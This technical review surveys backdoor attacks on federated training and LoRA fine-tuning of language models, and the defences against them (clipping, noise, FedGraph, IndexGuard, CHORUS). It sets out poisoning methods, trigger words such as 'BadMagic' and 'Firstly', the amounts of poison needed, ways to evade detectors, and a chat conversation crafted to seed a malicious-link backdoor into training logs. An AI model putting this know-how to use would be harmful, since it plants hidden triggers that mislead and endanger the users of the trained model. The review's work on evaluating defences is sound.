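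McMahan and colleagues introduced per-layer clipping in 2017, but it helped little on their language model, a small LSTM with 1.35 million parameters in 11 arrays. Total clipping limits between 10 and 20 had at most a small effect on training, whether they clipped globally or per layer. Results on text Transformers are mixed. Pelikan and colleagues cite a study without federated learning in which per-layer clipping clearly improved results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, but did no better than global clipping in many other settings.

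### Apple's test on speech recognition

Pelikan and colleagues pretrained a speech recogniser with 255 million parameters on 100 hours of read English speech. They then trained it further on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, treating each of 34,753 speakers as one client. About 1,024 clients took part in each of 2,000 rounds, with a total clipping limit of 0.01. The table shows test-set word error rates in percent, where $\sigma$ is the noise in the average update relative to the clipping limit.

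| Noise $\sigma$ | Global clipping | Per-layer, uniform | Per-layer, dimension-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9 | 19.1 | – |
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 26.7 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 31.1 | 21.2 | 20.4 |
| $10\times10^{-6}$ | – | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| $50\times10^{-6}$ | – | 31.3 | 30.6 |

The type of clipping hardly mattered until noise was added. Global clipping then gave the recogniser a 31% error rate at $\sigma=3\times10^{-6}$, while per-layer clipping allowed about 17 times as much noise before the error rate reached that level.

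A rough calculation for an attention output layer with 768 × 768 weights shows why. The noise has the same standard deviation for every parameter, $0.01\times3\times10^{-6}=3\times10^{-8}$, so its norm over the layer is about $2.3\times10^{-5}$. Suppose a client's update changes the layer by $10^{-3}$. Global clipping shrinks a typical update from 0.7 to 0.01, which reduces the layer's change to $1.4\times10^{-5}$, less than the noise. Per-layer clipping, with a dimension-based limit of $4.8\times10^{-4}$ for this layer, leaves a change about 20 times as large as the noise.

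The study's main result is that word error rate rises by 1.3 percentage points with a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon=7.2$ and by 4.6 points with $\varepsilon=4.5$. These figures compare the dimension-based results of 20.4% and 23.7% with 19.1% for per-layer clipping without noise. The guarantees are extrapolations. They would require about 70 million and 7 million clients respectively, with about 200,000 in each round, and Pelikan and colleagues assume that the word error rate would stay the same at that scale. In the simulations, $\varepsilon$ was above ten million, which is too large to give any meaningful privacy.

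The benefit of per-layer clipping varied with the language. At $\sigma=3\times10^{-6}$, it lowered the word error rate only from 16.2% to 16.0% in French and from 12.1% to 12.0% in German, the two languages in which layer normalisation did not dominate. In English, the rate still fell from 21.6% to 17.8% with a better pretrained model. Pelikan and colleagues could not rule out that the languages differed because each round included about 16% of the French and German speakers but only 3% of the English ones.

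Noise in the feed-forward layers raised the word error rate by far the most. Adding noise to any other single group of layers barely changed it, and halving the noise in the feed-forward layers clearly lowered it. Choe and colleagues found that a backdoor in GPT-2 lasts well in the feed-forward layers. If the same is true of speech recognisers, noise would reduce accuracy most in the layers where defenders most need to add it.

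### How the server's optimiser changes the effect of clipping

Pelikan and colleagues did not simply add the average update to the model. Their server used LAMB, an optimiser that rescales the step in each layer:

$$\theta_h\leftarrow\theta_h-\eta\,\frac{\lVert\theta_h\rVert}{\lVert u_h\rVert}\,u_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ stands for the weights of layer $h$, $\eta$ for the learning rate, and $u_h$ for the step computed from the clients' average update. Each layer moves in proportion to the size of its own weights, however small the clients' updates are. When Pelikan and colleagues trained from random weights with eight clients per round, the word error rate was 67% with LAMB and 86% with plain gradient descent on the server. The gap was about two points when they started from a model pretrained on other Common Voice speakers.

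LAMB also changes what a clipping limit does. Without noise, Pelikan and colleagues could lower the limit to $10^{-8}$ without harming the recogniser, because LAMB scaled the steps back up. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the limit capped how far an attacker could move the model in one round, but with LAMB it mainly controls how much each client counts relative to the others. A very tight limit may therefore stop attackers from gaining an advantage by enlarging their updates, without harming honest training.

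But LAMB could also strengthen a backdoor in a layer that honest clients barely change. Suppose nine clients send the honest update from the four-layer example and one sends the update concentrated in the second layer. Assume the honest updates are identical and the malicious one is at right angles to them. If we leave out LAMB's separate adjustment of individual parameters, the malicious part of the second layer's step is 67% of the step's length under global clipping and 22% under per-layer clipping. LAMB scales the whole step to full size in both cases. Anyone combining clipping with such an optimiser should test the two together.

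### Would per-layer clipping weaken a backdoor?

Pelikan and colleagues studied privacy with only honest clients and did not measure attack success rates. Per-layer clipping may also weaken backdoors concentrated in one layer, but this is an inference that needs testing.

The inference rests on the geometry of the limits. Under the uniform budget, a malicious update confined to $k$ of $H$ layers can have a norm of at most

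$$C\sqrt{\frac{k}{H}}$$

With 100 layers, per-layer clipping allows an attacker who changes only one layer a tenth of the total limit, and one who changes five layers 22%, whereas global clipping allows the full limit in both cases. This restriction applies even when honest updates are well balanced across layers, so a French or German recogniser could gain protection even if its word error rate hardly improves. An attacker can avoid the restriction by spreading the backdoor over all the layers, but this may make the backdoor less durable or harm the main task. Per-layer clipping also fails to stop a backdoor that needs only a very small change.

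The choice of budget matters for text. The dimension-based budget gave the best speech recogniser, but it sets higher limits for larger layers, and the largest layer in many language models is the embedding table. DistilBERT's table holds about 23 million of the model's 66 million parameters, so its limit would be 60% of $C$. A uniform budget over the model's roughly 100 parameter arrays would reduce that to 10%. A defender worried about rare trigger words could go further and clip the table row by row, although this too is untested.

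Limits based on the size of honest clients' updates seem more promising than either formula. The server could clip each layer's update to the median norm for that layer across clients, as FLAME does for whole updates. The convergence analysis by Pelikan and colleagues offers some support for this approach. It includes a clipping error proportional to $\sum_h M_h^2/C_h^2$, where $M_h$ bounds the gradient in layer $h$ and $C_h$ is that layer's clipping limit. Minimising this term alone for a fixed $\sum_h C_h^2$ gives $C_h^2\propto M_h$, so layers with larger honest gradients should get higher limits.

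Secure aggregation complicates this because the server can't see the norms of individual clients' updates. It would have to choose the limits in advance and rely on clients to apply them, but a malicious client could ignore them. Sun and colleagues pointed out that cryptographic range proofs could show that an update is within its limit, but in 2019 efficient versions were still a research problem.

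*Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) applies rules such as Krum to each layer separately, using cosine distance and clipping to the median norm. This stops layers with many parameters from dominating the comparison. The method keeps the original rule's theoretical guarantee, but that guarantee does not rule out a backdoor.

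*FedSurrogate* (2026) targets backdoors by screening clients. It finds the layers where clients' updates differ most in direction and clusters the clients using only those layers. This first pass wrongly flags many honest clients when their data differ, so the method needs further stages. Attackers can also target particular layers. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that such backdoors got past existing defences in several networks.

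A fair test would tune per-layer and global clipping to the same main-task performance, then compare attack success rates under each method for a backdoor in one layer and for a backdoor spread over many layers. Using the same clipping threshold $C$ for both would not make the test fair, because the two methods would still shorten honest updates by different amounts.

### How much noise a model can tolerate

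Noise involves a more direct trade-off, because it disturbs useful changes as well as malicious ones. In McMahan and colleagues' next-word experiments, accuracy fell from 17.6% without noise to 17.5%, 17.0% and 16.3% at standard deviations of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.012. With 100 clients per round, meaningful privacy would have required a standard deviation of 0.2, which destroyed accuracy. Averaging over thousands of clients per round reduced the noise needed, but training the most accurate private model this way took about 60 times as much computation.

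McMahan and colleagues also checked whether noise pushed the model away from rare words, whose vectors honest clients seldom update. They saw little sign of this until the noise had damaged the model as a whole. This helps users with unusual vocabularies, but it also fits Yoo and Kwak's finding that noise the model can tolerate leaves rare-word backdoors almost intact.

Large language models seem to tolerate very little noise. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), each client clipped its update to a norm of 5 and added noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-4}$ times that limit. This was the most noise that allowed stable training, and it still clearly reduced performance. Multipliers of $5\times10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ did much more harm. Kim and colleagues used a multiplier of $10^{-3}$ for FLAME on GPT-2, which may have reduced the model's accuracy considerably, though the comparison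 is rough because the two set-ups differ in their clipping limits and in who adds the noise.

*PVBRF-ID* (2026) measured the trade-off between blocking backdoors and preserving main-task performance in a classifier that detects intrusions into company networks. Clipping alone removed a backdoor whose update was three times its normal size. When the update was its normal size, clipping or noise alone left the attack success rate at 99%. The results below are for clipping each update, adding noise and limiting the size of the average together. Main-task performance is given as macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over all classes.

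| Noise multiplier | Attack success rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 100% | 0.708 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.689 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.680 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.615 |

The middle setting looks like a reasonable compromise. However, the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, reduced the attack success rate to 5% without any noise.

Noise can also undermine screening. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when malicious clients add privacy noise as instructed, their backdoors become weaker but their updates become harder to distinguish from honest ones. Malicious clients who colluded to exploit this reached an average attack success rate of 90% against six defences, including Multi-Krum and FLAME, on image and text data. The server should therefore screen updates before adding noise where the privacy design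 allows it. Pelikan and colleagues add noise to each client's update before averaging, so a screening defence placed after the noise step would receive only noisy updates.

Noise can also be adjusted by layer, but methods designed for privacy aim to protect clients' data, not to stop backdoors. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) estimates how much private information each layer reveals and adds noise accordingly, which reduces total noise by about 46%. A layer that reveals little about clients' data could still carry a backdoor, and this method might then protect that layer less than uniform noise would.

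If the server has some clean data, it can instead fine-tune the model to try to remove backdoors that survive clipping. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) did this with 2,000 examples, clipping the gradients to keep fine-tuning stable. With a well-chosen gradient limit, this removed a simple backdoor that one malicious client in 20 had planted in ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier. The method is meant for backdoors that change the model only slightly, which clipping tends to let through.

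## Screening updates when clients train only LoRA adapters

When clients train only LoRA adapters, the server receives two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, for each weight matrix that the clients adapt. Comparing clients then takes much less memory and time, but the server loses some of the evidence that other defences rely on. Another problem is that most servers average $A$ and $B$ separately, while the model uses their product $BA$.

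### What the server can still see

LLaMA2-7B has about 6.7 billion parameters. When Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph on this model, each client's adapter had only 16.8 million, the number needed to adapt two attention matrices in each of the 32 layers at rank 32. Ten such adapters take up about 0.7 gigabytes, compared with 280 gigabytes for ten full updates of a 7-billion-parameter model. Having fewer parameters may also make a backdoor easier to detect. If a backdoor changes only a few of $d$ parameters, its visibility in a distance measured over the whole update falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. The same changes would be about 20 times as visible in an update 400 times smaller, provided that honest clients' adapters vary no more per parameter than full updates do.

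Freezing the backbone also fixes the embedding table and the output layer. A malicious client can't hide a backdoor in a rare word's row of the embedding table, but defences that look for changes there, including row-by-row checks, the median over the table and Fed-FA's correction for the word table, no longer help. The backdoor has to work through the adapted layers, which differ between projects. The adapter size in Chen and colleagues' tests suggests that they left the feed-forward layers frozen. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) adapted both the attention and the feed-forward layers in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*.

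Freezing also preserves any backdoor that was in the backbone from the start, since honest clients can counteract it only through the adapter.

### Averaging A and B separately

Suppose two clients adapt a single weight, so that $A$ and $B$ are single numbers. One client sends $A=1$ and $B=0$, and the other sends $A=0$ and $B=1$. The product $BA$ is 0 for both clients, so neither adapter changes the model. But the server averages $A$ and $B$ separately and gets 0.5 for each, and the product of these averages is 0.25.

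*PreLort* (2026) traces this error to cross-client terms, which multiply one client's $B$ by another client's $A$. For $N$ clients with equal weights,

$$\bar B\bar A=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}B_iA_j,\qquad \frac1N\sum_i B_iA_i-\bar B\bar A=\frac1N\sum_i(B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A).$$

The second formula gives the error, which is large when clients' matrices differ a lot and those differences are related. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds across rounds and may grow when clients train for more steps between rounds.

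When the server averages the clients' $B$ and $A$ matrices separately, the global update is $\bar B\bar A$. With ten clients, 90 of its 100 terms combine matrices from two different clients. Checking each client's own product $B_iA_i$ covers none of those 90 terms, so the server should also check the global update. For example, it could compare $\bar B\bar A$ with the average of the clients' products, and run the new model on test prompts before sending it out. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, show that a malicious client can exploit separate averaging to degrade or bias a model's outputs, although their attack does not plant a trigger.

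*Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) gives the usual reason for averaging $A$ and $B$ separately, which is that clients need both to continue training and the server cannot split an averaged product back into such a pair. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) splits the averaged product approximately, using singular value decomposition to find a close match of the original rank. The match kept a mean of 94.6% of the averaged update, measured by singular values.

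Two other methods remove the error. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages $A$ and $B$ separately and adds the missing difference to the frozen weights. The result is exact, but the "frozen" weights change in every round, so a defender has to check them too. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) trains the two matrices in turn. If all clients keep the same $A$ during a round, every $A_i-\bar A$ is zero, and so is the error. Both methods are meant to improve training, so a defender would still have to test how they affect backdoors.

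### Comparing products instead of pairs

Different pairs $(A, B)$ can have the same product $BA$. A client with $A=4$ and $B=1$ makes the same change to the model as one with $A=1$ and $B=4$, yet the Euclidean distance between the two pairs is about 4.2. More generally, $BA=(BR)(R^{-1}A)$ for any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $R$.

For this reason, Biswas and colleagues compare products when they test a filter based on the direction of updates. In *IndexGuard*, Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026) compare the entries of $A$ and $B$ directly, pointing out that all clients start each round from the same adapter, so each entry has the same meaning for every client. This is reasonable for clients that train as instructed, but a malicious client can choose $R$ freely, so comparing products seems safer.

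The server doesn't have to build the large matrices to compare products. The dot product of two clients' products is

$$\langle B_iA_i,\,B_jA_j\rangle=\operatorname{tr}\!\big[(B_i^\top B_j)(A_jA_i^\top)\big],$$

and both brackets are only $r\times r$. Lengths, distances and cosines all follow from such dot products. For the LLaMA2-7B adapters described above, the full products would contain about a billion numbers per client. To compare updates rather than whole adapters, the server first subtracts the product it sent out, which at most doubles the rank.

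### FedGraph: grouping clients by their position in a graph

FedGraph is based on the observation that malicious clients' updates resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. Malicious clients all train towards the same backdoor, while honest clients train on different data.

1. It computes the cosine similarity between every two clients' adapter updates and links the two clients if the similarity exceeds 0.8.
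2. It describes each client $i$ by three numbers:

$$\text{degree}_i=|N_i|,\qquad \text{betweenness}_i=\sum_{u,v\ne i}\frac{p_{uv}^{(i)}}{p_{uv}},\qquad \text{closeness}_i=\Big(\sum_j \ell_{ij}\Big)^{-1}$$

3. It runs HDBSCAN on these numbers and, like FLAME, looks for a group of at least $n/2+1$ clients.
4. It averages the updates of that group and discards the rest.

Degree centrality counts the clients linked to client $i$, which form the set $N_i$. Betweenness centrality measures how often $i$ lies on the shortest routes between other clients, where $p_{uv}$ is the number of shortest routes from $u$ to $v$ and $p_{uv}^{(i)}$ is the number of those that go through $i$. Closeness centrality is high when the distances $\ell_{ij}$ from $i$ to the other clients are short.

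Chen and colleagues give two examples with four malicious and six honest clients. In one, the malicious clients were all linked to each other and the honest clients had no links. FedGraph could group the honest clients together because the three numbers were zero for each of them. FLAME, which clusters the models themselves, would have struggled to find a group of six similar honest models.

In the other example, the honest clients were also all linked to each other, and they were closer together than the malicious ones. FedGraph could still separate the groups, because each honest client had five links and each malicious client had three. The method therefore needs most clients to be honest and to occupy similar positions in the graph, and malicious clients to occupy different ones. It doesn't strictly need the malicious clients to be closer together than the honest ones.

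Betweenness was zero for every client in both examples, but Chen and colleagues found it the most useful of the three measures. Without it, FedGraph caught 84.5% of malicious updates, down from 95.5%. Betweenness presumably helps in rounds where the groups are less distinct.

A lone malicious client has no accomplices to link to, so it can look just like an honest client without links. FedGraph caught a lone attacker only 30% to 40% of the time, though the attack was also weak in these tests. Without any defence, the attack success rate was at most 37%, and it was 0% for three of the five triggers. When three malicious clients used a phrase giving the current year as their trigger, FedGraph caught only 17% of their updates, and the attack success rate was 34%, compared with 31% without a defence.

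The same logic can harm honest clients. If four hospitals had very similar records and the other six clients had little in common, FedGraph would probably discard the hospitals.

### What FedGraph's results show

The main tests used LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models. Four of the ten clients were malicious, and they poisoned half of their training examples and enlarged their updates by 20%. The baseline defences were FLAME and FreqFed, which clusters clients by the low-frequency components of their weights.

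The attackers used five triggers, including "BadMagic", and wanted the model to answer harmful requests (jailbreak), insult the user (negative sentiment), refuse harmless requests (refusal) or label film reviews wrongly (misclassification). The table gives the published attack success rates in percent, which we averaged over the five triggers and three models. The last three columns are for inputs with the trigger.

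| Goal | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 42 | 41 | 43 | 42 | 5 |
| Negative sentiment | 2 | 42 | 41 | 43 | 1 |
| Refusal | 1 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 3 |
| Misclassification | 40 | 67 | 76 | 67 | 41 |

The negative sentiment and refusal attacks behave like ordinary backdoors, in that the model often produces the attacker's output when the trigger is present and almost never does otherwise. FedGraph nearly eliminates both attacks on average, although two triggers still made LLaMA refuse 15% and 18% of requests.

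The jailbreak rates are nearly the same with and without the trigger, so they show a general loss of safety, not a backdoor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbroken model can answer harmful requests without a trigger. FedGraph's low rate is still a good result because it means the filter kept out most of the harmful training, but it provides no evidence about hidden triggers.

For misclassification, attack success rates under FedGraph range from 29% to 50%, which contradicts the abstract's statement that FedGraph consistently reduces them to below 10%. Even so, the backdoor is probably gone, because the trigger barely changes the average rate (41% with it, 40% without). If the attacker's target is "negative" and many of the test reviews really are negative, a clean model would often give that answer too. Measuring the rate only on positive reviews would have avoided this problem.

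Some figures for the rival defences are hard to explain. Chen and colleagues tested refusal on 100 prompts but list rates such as 0.75% and 0.78%, which a single run on 100 prompts cannot produce. On Qwen, FLAME's refusal rates are between 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points below the undefended ones for all five triggers. With so few prompts, chance alone should cause larger differences. Anyone who wants to rank these defences would need to repeat the comparison.

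The detection rates suggest why FLAME and FreqFed can make matters worse. In the negative-sentiment test on LLaMA, FLAME discarded honest updates more often than malicious ones, which raised the malicious share of the average from 40% to about 53%. FreqFed discarded 23% of the malicious updates and 52% of the honest ones, which raised the malicious share to about 51%. FedGraph discarded 95.5% of the malicious updates and 2.3% of the honest ones.

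Chen and colleagues also tried other defences in the same test. Adding enough noise for differential privacy with $\varepsilon=3$ reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the model then produced nonsense. The rate remained as high as 87% with FLAME's noise step alone and 91% with RFA, another robust aggregation rule. Jiang and colleagues' survey also covers SecFFT, a defence for federated fine-tuning that combines two methods against covert backdoors.

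Uneven data weakened FedGraph's detection only moderately. The average share of malicious updates it caught fell from 98% to 85% as clients' data became more uneven, though for the current-year trigger it fell to 56%. The clients' data differed only in text length, so clients with different topics or languages could be harder to group. Without a defence, the attack's average success rate was 56% with the most uneven data and 73% with nearly even data, although Chen and colleagues write that uneven data make the attack stronger.

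### Comparing adapters under secure aggregation

FedGraph needs to see every client's adapter, which secure aggregation prevents. The method of Dogani and colleagues, IndexGuard, needs much less information. Each client tells the server only where its $K$ largest adapter changes are, not how large they are. For the resulting sets of positions $S_i$ and $S_j$, the server computes the overlap

$$\text{IOS}_{ij}=\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{K}$$

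and clusters the clients. It flags a cluster as suspicious if its members overlap unusually strongly and it is not the largest cluster. The remaining clients then send their adapters through secure aggregation.

This method uses the same observation as FedGraph. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, nine of the 30 clients were malicious and used a writing style as the trigger. Overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.41 between pairs of malicious clients and from 0.24 to 0.33 between pairs of honest clients. Because some values fall in both ranges, a single pair is weak evidence, but the pattern across all pairs was clear enough to separate the groups.

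In the main tests, six of the 30 clients were malicious and poisoned 5% of their data. IndexGuard classified between 98% and 100% of clients correctly for rare-word, sentence, syntactic and style triggers. Its accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point when clients' data became more uneven. But excluding clients also removes their useful data, and main-task accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.5% for BERT on film reviews and from 69.0% to 65.1% for Llama-2-7B on news articles.

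IndexGuard mainly targets malicious clients that share a trigger. Dogani and colleagues justify this focus by showing that shared triggers are more dangerous. Without a defence, three clients with the same trigger reached an attack success rate of nearly 99% in nine rounds, while three with different triggers averaged 33% after ten. A lone attacker is again a problem, because the server can compute the overlap within a cluster only if the cluster has at least two members. A malicious client could also report false positions. Dogani and colleagues propose preventing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the server verify the report without seeing the adapter.

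Both methods look for malicious clients, and *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) finds such defences ineffective when honest clients hold the poisoned data.

### Classifying adapters as honest or malicious

A server can also train a classifier to recognise malicious adapters. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained one to detect clients that train on harmful answers without any trigger. Such training causes the kind of general loss of safety seen in FedGraph's jailbreak tests. They simulated ten clients, three of which took part in each round. Judged by a simple text-matching rule, Llama3.1-8B handled 91% of harmful requests safely when all the clients were honest, but only 52% when three of the ten were malicious.

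Multi-Krum raised it only to 60% and FLAME to 53%. On another mix of data, both did worse than no defence. This is not a fair test of Multi-Krum, though, because Krum's condition $2f+2<n$ allows no malicious clients when only three clients take part, and by calculation 71% of the rounds would have included at least one malicious client.

Tao and colleagues' classifier is a logistic regression on the changes to the first layer's $B$ matrices, scaled to unit length. The server trains it on labelled examples before federation starts, then gives suspicious clients less weight. Depending on the version, this kept 84% to 92% of responses safe in the same test, and training took about 3% longer.

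Tao and colleagues acknowledge several practical limits of the method. All clients must start from the same random adapter that the server used to train the classifier, because the effect of an entry in $B$ depends on the $A$ that it multiplies. Each new backbone probably needs its own classifier. The classifier also becomes less precise as the global model changes, so two of the three versions fix the clients' weights after 20 rounds.

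Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on different examples from the same datasets that the simulated clients used, so their results don't show whether it would recognise malicious clients with unfamiliar data. Biswas and colleagues found that another classifier based on adapter weights had learned to recognise missing averaging rather than the backdoor. It recognised an attacker that ignored everyone else's adapters. When the attacker averaged them in, as honest participants do, the classifier caught none of the attacker's 22 adapters, although the backdoor worked every time.

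### Fine-tuning without a central server

Some organisations may want to fine-tune a model together without a central server. Each participant trains its own adapter, sends it to a few neighbours and averages the adapters it receives with its own. Biswas and colleagues simulated this with 16 participants, each with three neighbours. One participant was malicious and trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic".

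The backdoor spread because honest participants absorbed part of it and passed it on. By the last three rounds, the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours was between 48% and 63%, depending on the model and data. In one setting, the rate stayed close to normal for the first 12 of 24 rounds and then rose sharply, so a shorter test could have missed the backdoor. A single attacker can do considerable damage, although one attacker had little effect in most of FedGraph's tests.

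A participant with three neighbours has too few adapters to tell which one is unusual. CHORUS, a defence by Biswas and colleagues, instead tests how each adapter behaves. Each of its two tests precedes the actual request with a few sample requests and answers, which language models tend to imitate.

Each prompt in the first test shows the model refusing a request that contains an arbitrary word, then makes another request containing the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal more readily than a clean one, even if the word is not the attacker's trigger. Every recipient of an adapter runs 30 such prompts, and the recipients reject the adapter if most of them find that it refuses more than 25% of the time. Malicious adapters refused 93% of the prompts on average in round 3 and 47% in round 24, while honest ones never averaged much above 10%.

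The second test looks for a memorised answer. The receivers show the adapter a helpful sample answer and collect phrases that it nevertheless keeps producing. For each phrase $y$, they measure how much more likely it becomes when a sample contains it:

$$\Delta(\theta,y)=\mathbb E\big[\ell_\theta(y\mid \text{sample with }y)-\ell_\theta(y\mid\text{sample without }y)\big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token under adapter $\theta$. An adapter that has memorised the phrase already gives it a high probability, which the sample hardly changes. Each receiver divides the result for the sender's adapter by the result for its own and rejects the sender if the ratio is below 0.1. For the attacker's refusal sentence, one receiver measured 1.07 for its own adapter and −0.08 for the attacker's, a ratio of −0.07.

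In the main experiments, CHORUS caught every malicious adapter in every round and rejected at most 4.7% of the honest ones. The average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours was at most 2.2%, close to the 1.7% that remained when Biswas and colleagues removed exactly the malicious adapters. Each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the malicious adapters. When an attacker trained its adapter specifically to pass the first test, the adapter passed by round 15, but the second test still caught it.

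The rival defence was AlignIns, which compares the directions and signs of updates. It rejected 34% to 37% of the honest adapters and missed between 3% and 25% of the malicious ones. The high rejection rate comes partly from its default threshold, which rejects adapters more than one standard deviation from the median. With only three adapters to compare, one exceeds this threshold in nearly every round.

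The main drawback of CHORUS is the computing time it adds. Training took 3.0 to 4.1 times as long as without a defence, mostly because each receiver has to generate text with every adapter it tests. The extra communication was negligible.

Biswas and colleagues tested only backdoors that cause refusals, and their first test counts refusal phrases. Detecting an attacker that wants biased or insulting answers would require a different version. The second test's threshold of 0.1 also needs checking for each new model. In one set of runs, the highest ratio for a malicious adapter was 0.024 and the lowest for an honest one was 0.110, so a slightly higher threshold would have misclassified an honest adapter as malicious. Finally, even in tests with two or three attackers, no honest participant had more than one malicious neighbour.

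A central server could run the same two tests on each client's adapter. The running time would grow with the number of clients, whereas FedGraph's grows with the number of client pairs. The server would need access to the individual adapters and to a clean adapter for comparison. The previous global adapter is the obvious choice, provided it does not already contain the backdoor.

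## Poisoned data held by honest clients

FedGraph, IndexGuard and most other screening defences are designed to detect a few malicious clients among many clean ones. They have much less signal to use when the poison arrives in the training text, because many honest clients may then each hold a few poisoned examples, train as instructed and together plant a backdoor that none of them intended.

### How poisoned text reaches honest clients

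Instruction tuning trains a language model on requests paired with good answers. Organisations usually get some of these pairs by downloading public collections, paying crowd workers or reusing their users' conversations. An attacker can add examples to any of these sources without joining the federation. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) put the cost of poisoning such data at no more than $100.

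A real ChatGPT conversation illustrates the risk. The user told the model to end its answer with an invitation to click a malicious link whenever a question contained a word like "Firstly". The user then asked a question beginning with "Firstly" about how much the sun weighs, and got the correct mass followed by the link. If a company later trains on its conversation logs, that last exchange becomes a poisoned example. "Firstly" is a natural trigger, so people who don't know about the attack will set it off. Other triggers are strings that ordinary text doesn't contain, such as "tq".

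An affected client's update shows no signs of manipulation, and excluding the client wastes clean data. If a tenth of its examples are poisoned, the server loses nine clean examples for every poisoned one it excludes.

### How much poison is enough

Zhao, Hu and Liu trained Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer factual questions, using rank-4 LoRA adapters. Training ran for 100 rounds across ten clients with evenly distributed data. The attack success rate exceeded 70% when 2% of every client's data was poisoned, and levelled off near 95% from 6% upwards. With 10% poisoned, it ranged from 92.8% to 99.5% across both models, two question sets and both kinds of trigger. The word "Firstly" worked about as well as the inserted strings as a trigger. Main-task accuracy fell only slightly as the share of poisoned data grew, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

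Spreading poisoned data thinly across clients seems to help the attacker. When one client in ten had 10% poisoned data, the attack success rate stayed below 1%. It passed 60% when four in ten did, but that meant 4% of all the training data were poisoned, twice as much as in the test that spread 2% over all clients.

Averaging explains part of this. Suppose each of ten clients pushes the model by 1 in the backdoor direction and by 5 in a random direction of its own. The average keeps the full push of 1, while the random parts largely cancel, leaving about 1.6.

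Adding clean data may not dilute the threat either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with dataset size. They report the same pattern for fine-tuning.

A small number of poisoned examples can implant a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters centrally on 546 clean examples plus some poisoned ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10 poisoned examples had almost no effect, but 25 gave an attack success rate of 100%. On a related 7-billion-parameter model, 15 were enough.

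### The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio

To follow a backdoor through training, Zhao, Hu and Liu treat each affected client's update as a mixture:

$$\Delta_k\approx(1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{bd}}+\epsilon_k$$

The first term comes from ordinary learning, the second from the poisoned examples, and $\epsilon_k$ is noise. In a simulation, the researcher knows which clients are affected and can estimate the backdoor direction from the difference between the two groups' average updates:

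$$\hat v=\frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}}-\bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}}-\bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio compares the part of the global update $\Delta$ that lies along this direction with everything else:

$$\text{BSNR}=\frac{\lVert\text{Proj}_{\hat v}\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta-\text{Proj}_{\hat v}\Delta\rVert^2}$$

If the global update has length 3 along $\hat v$ and 4 in all other directions together, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56. (This is not the same as relative backdoor strength.)

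The ratio rises quickly in the early rounds, because the model still gets the poisoned examples wrong and they produce large gradients. It peaks when the model is learning the backdoor fastest, then decays slowly. Once the model reliably gives the attacker's answer, poisoned examples produce almost no loss, and the updates of affected clients start to look like those of clean clients. A server that starts screening late may therefore find no difference between clients even though the model has fully learned the backdoor.

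Zhao, Hu and Liu also varied the share $\rho$ of affected clients. The more clients were affected, the earlier the peak came. Its height grew until about half the clients were affected and then fell. The fall doesn't mean that the backdoor gets weaker. With equally weighted clients,

$$\Delta=\bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,(\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}}-\bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}),$$

so for a given gap between the groups, the backdoor's contribution keeps growing with $\rho$. Zhao, Hu and Liu attribute the fall to measurement, since the average of a few remaining clean clients is a poor reference. If every client is affected, there is no clean group left and the ratio cannot be calculated at all.

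### Screening works while affected clients are a minority

Zhao, Hu and Liu tested Krum, FreqFed and FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates to the real ones before applying a robust rule such as the median. When fewer than half the clients held poisoned data, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero and lowered main-task accuracy by 1% to 2% on average. With FoundationFL, the attack success rate rose much as it did without a defence. All three methods failed when most clients held poisoned data.

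The abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which overstates the results. Krum and FreqFed did work when only a minority of clients were affected. The easiest cases are weak evidence of this, because with one client in ten affected, the attack failed even without a defence.

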